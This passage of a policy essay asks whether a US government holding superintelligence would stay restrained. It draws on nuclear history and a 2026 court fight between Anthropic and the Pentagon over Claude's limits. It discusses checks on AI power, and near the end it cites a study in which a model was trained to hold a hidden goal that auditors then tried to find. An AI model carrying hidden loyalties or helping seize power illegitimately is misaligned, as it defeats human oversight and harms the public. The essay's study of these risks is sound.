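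But the American nuclear monopoly was also much weaker than it sounds. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. It kept them unassembled, and by 1948 it had only about 30 bombers able to carry them. The Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning Western Europe. American voters wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.5 million in 1947.

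If premises 2 and 3 are true, the holder of superintelligence would have none of these problems. It could disarm its rival without a long war and occupy the territory with robots instead of conscripts. Supporters can therefore learn less from Truman's restraint the more decisive they expect superintelligence to be. A future president might share his moral reluctance, but a bloodless victory would give less reason for it than the destruction of cities did.

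Supporters can also point to the Baruch Plan, in which the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June, adding punishments for violators that no Security Council member could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working.

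The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A UN commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The offer was generous by the standards of great powers, but it asked Stalin to stop his bomb programme and accept inspectors while the United States stayed armed. He probably wouldn't have agreed to any terms that left him without a bomb.

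Aschenbrenner's proposed bargain with the losers of the race has a similar weakness. It includes an American promise not to interfere in their affairs, which the United States could break whenever it liked if it had a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help states make binding commitments. For example, the United States might let Chinese inspectors verify that its military AI would refuse to attack China, but China would have to stake its survival on the inspection being accurate.

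### The same system after an election

A superintelligence built under one president would pass to the next, so premise 7 has to hold for every future president. Many people who would trust a president they voted for to control it would be horrified to see the other party's candidate in charge.

A new government can undo most of its predecessor's bad decisions. But a president who used superintelligence to end fair elections would have no fairly elected successor to undo that decision, so even a small risk in each term adds up. The table uses the same assumed risk for every four-year term.

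| Risk in each term | Risk over 40 years | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 22% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% |

After losing the November 2020 election, President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state to "find" 11,780 votes and pressed Vice President Mike Pence to block the count in Congress. Both refused, and Joe Biden took office. American institutions passed this hard test because particular people refused, and an AI system in the same position might comply.

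A new president can also revoke the rules a predecessor made. Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report from September 2026 in which Trump said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. Even if that is true, elections don't guarantee that a president will be smart or show restraint.

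### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to allow two uses of its model Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

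On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

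The government argues that elected leaders, rather than Anthropic's unelected chief executive, Dario Amodei, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that commanders need to know a model won't refuse in the middle of an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Emil Michael, who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) also defends the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

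Anthropic argues that Claude isn't reliable enough to kill people without human supervision, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. American agencies can, for example, buy people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Human analysts could never study all of it, but an AI could combine it into a profile of every citizen. A promise to use AI lawfully is therefore a weak limit on surveillance until Congress updates the law. Anthropic also pointed out that its restrictions existed only in the contract. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model the Pentagon was already running.

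The government lost the first major ruling. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied the company due process and misused a law meant to counter sabotage by adversaries. Lin noted that the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

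On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny explains that this designation rests on a broader law, from 2018, and that the majority thought a supplier could be a risk whatever its motives. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the court wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might train one to withhold functions the Pentagon needed (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a company that openly enforces its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it refused the Pentagon's demands.

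The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

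This gives premise 7 some support, because Anthropic refused the president, sued him and won a large part of its case. But the government tried to cripple the company for withholding AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses that would most reduce a ruler's need for human helpers. There is no evidence that the government wanted the AI for anything illegal. Anthropic's refusal also didn't keep such AI from the Pentagon for long, since OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break.

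The courts were slow too. Lin's final ruling came six months after Trump's order, which could be far too late during an intelligence explosion. Judges may also hesitate in an emergency. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes an earlier order in which the appeals court was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". A president in a race to superintelligence would almost certainly claim there was an emergency.

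### People who have no vote

About 96% of the world's people can't vote in American elections. Even the terms Anthropic defended protected only Americans from mass surveillance and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence. US law makes a similar distinction, allowing the NSA to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant.

Democracies have often restrained themselves at home but not abroad. Britain extended the vote at home while it ruled India, and in 1953 the United States helped overthrow Iran's elected prime minister. Democracies have rarely fought one another, which should reassure allies somewhat. But in January 2025, President-elect Trump refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally.

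Britain's experience with the atomic bomb shows how little an ally's formal rights may be worth. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the two countries promised not to use the bomb without each other's consent. British scientists helped build it, and Britain gave its consent before the attack on Hiroshima. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain. Two years later Britain gave up its right of consent, and in 1952 it tested its own bomb.

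An ally shut out of an American superintelligence might want to build its own, as Britain built its own atomic bomb after the US ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, but it would have no time to do so if the American advantage were already decisive. Many people in Denmark or Japan would still prefer an American superintelligence to a Chinese one, but that preference wouldn't give them any way to object if an American president used the superintelligence against their interests.

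### The comparative defence

Defenders of premise 7 reply that somebody will probably control superintelligence, so the US government only has to be safer than the other candidates. Aschenbrenner points out that, even without superintelligence, the Chinese Communist Party has put about a million Uyghurs in camps, crushed Hong Kong's freedoms, and had police summon the families of people who protested overseas. No Chinese company could expect to beat its government in court, as Anthropic beat the US government in August. A chief executive who controlled superintelligence would answer to a board that might be easy to replace, and nobody could supervise thousands of separate owners.

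| Holder | What restrains it now | What might remain if AI did the work of its staff |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Elections, courts, Congress, the states, the press and its own staff | The same institutions, with fewer people to enforce their decisions |
| Chinese Communist Party | Rivals within the party, its own staff and fear of unrest | Rivals within the party, if they kept some control of the AI |
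| A company's chief executive | The board, employees, customers and the state | The state, unless the company could overpower it |
| Many separate holders | Laws and one another | One another, though nobody could stop every reckless holder |

The comparison favours the United States over China, and probably over a single chief executive. It is less convincing as an argument for a race, because a US project also changes the chance that anyone builds superintelligence. As an invented example, suppose the chance of permanent tyranny is 10% if the United States wins and 60% if China does. If the United States has an 80% chance of winning a race and China has 20%, the total risk is 20%. If an agreement to hold back left only a 30% chance that China would build superintelligence anyway, the risk would be 18%, so a person could trust Washington far more than Beijing and still reasonably oppose the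 race. If the chance of tyranny after an American victory were 5% instead of 10%, the race would be slightly safer than the agreement, at 16%.

The comparison also leaves out the choice between a well-restrained US government and a poorly restrained one. Supporters who rely on the comparison have good reason to want strong safeguards, since every safeguard that works makes US control of superintelligence safer.

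### Dividing control

Until the early 1950s, a civilian commission kept the United States' atomic bombs, while the armed forces had the aircraft to drop them. A superintelligence project could divide control in a similar way by giving the model weights to one agency and the data centres to another, and requiring a third body to approve military uses.

If each of three officials had a 10% chance of approving an abuse, and they decided independently, the chance that all three would approve it is 0.1%. If the same president appointed all of them and could dismiss them, the chance might be close to 10%. Requiring all three to approve would also block 27% of urgent, legitimate uses if each official had an independent 10% chance of wrongly blocking one. This adds to Aschenbrenner's worry about quick decisions in a crisis, although the officials could let the project defend itself immediately and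 require joint approval only for attacks.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one person could make all of those systems secretly loyal to them. Merging the leading laboratories would make this impossible, and would leave no company in Anthropic's position, able to refuse the government without controlling the only model.

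### Oversight by Congress and the courts

Secret work is hard to oversee from outside. Between 1979 and 2012, the court that approves surveillance for American intelligence agencies rejected 11 of about 34,000 requests, though it made the agencies change others. The court normally hears only the government's side. Congressional committees can question the agencies, but they depend heavily on what the agencies choose to tell them.

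Overseers of a superintelligence project would need their own technical staff, the right to inspect training, and protection for employees who report abuses. They would also need their own AI, because people can't check the work of millions of automated researchers. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, an executive agency, to supply Claude to all three branches of government. After Trump's order in February 2026, the agency immediately suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that federal agencies use. If Congress and the courts got their AI through such an agency, a president could cut them off when they needed it.

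### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Developers could train AI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, makes this case and warns of "AI henchmen" that would break the law for whoever employed them. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its general-access models to behave, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. If AI let a would-be dictator do without the thousands of people who could have refused to help, AI trained this way could partly replace that check.

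Someone still has to decide what the law means. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised that waterboarding and other brutal interrogation methods were legal. An AI that accepted the executive's reading of the law would have gone along with these methods, while one that relied on its own reading would be making decisions that belong to judges. An AI could instead decline to act in doubtful cases and refer them to a court. It shouldn't try to stop the president by itself, because an AI that overrules people whenever it thinks it knows better brings back the danger of humans losing control of AI.

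The Pentagon's victory in September makes this safeguard harder to adopt. A model that refuses only illegal orders could be supplied under a contract that allows all lawful uses, but the Pentagon and the developer may disagree about which orders are illegal. Under the majority's reading, good intentions would not protect the supplier.

Someone also has to check that the AI has no other loyalties. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only question the model and had no access to its weights or training data. Inspectors therefore have a reasonable chance of finding a hidden loyalty if the developer gives them full access, but a future model might hide it much better.

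### Sharing control with other countries

Allies can hold a real veto over a weapon if they control something it needs. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted American Thor nuclear missiles that needed two keys to launch, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. Allies could have a similar veto over a superintelligence if the hardware in the project's largest data centres would run only with their approval. This would answer part of the foreign objection, but only for countries inside the arrangement.

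Rendall and colleagues discuss proposals for a worldwide body with a monopoly on advanced AI research, modelled on the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans. They warn that these proposals would face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy. Members would have to accept intrusive inspections and agree on who could order the body to act. They would also need a way to restrain the body, because it would hold as much power as any state that won the race.

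### A constitutional approach

In 2024 the political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican constitutionalism to the control of superintelligence. This tradition holds that people are secure only when no one, at home or abroad, has unchecked power over them. For that security it relies on divided powers and mutual restraint, and little on a ruler's character. Deudney had earlier argued on the same grounds that nuclear weapons had given presidents a despotic power the Constitution was meant to prevent.

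Rendall and colleagues quote Deudney and Singh's view that a superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". A constitution depends on people enforcing it on one another, and nobody could enforce one on a ruler with such powers. On this approach, a country should set up and test checks on the ruler before it builds the system, and should not build it if no adequate check exists. A president who already has a decisive advantage will have little reason to accept new limits, so Congress would have to impose them while the project still needs its money, despite the objection from supporters of a race that China won't wait for Congress to finish.
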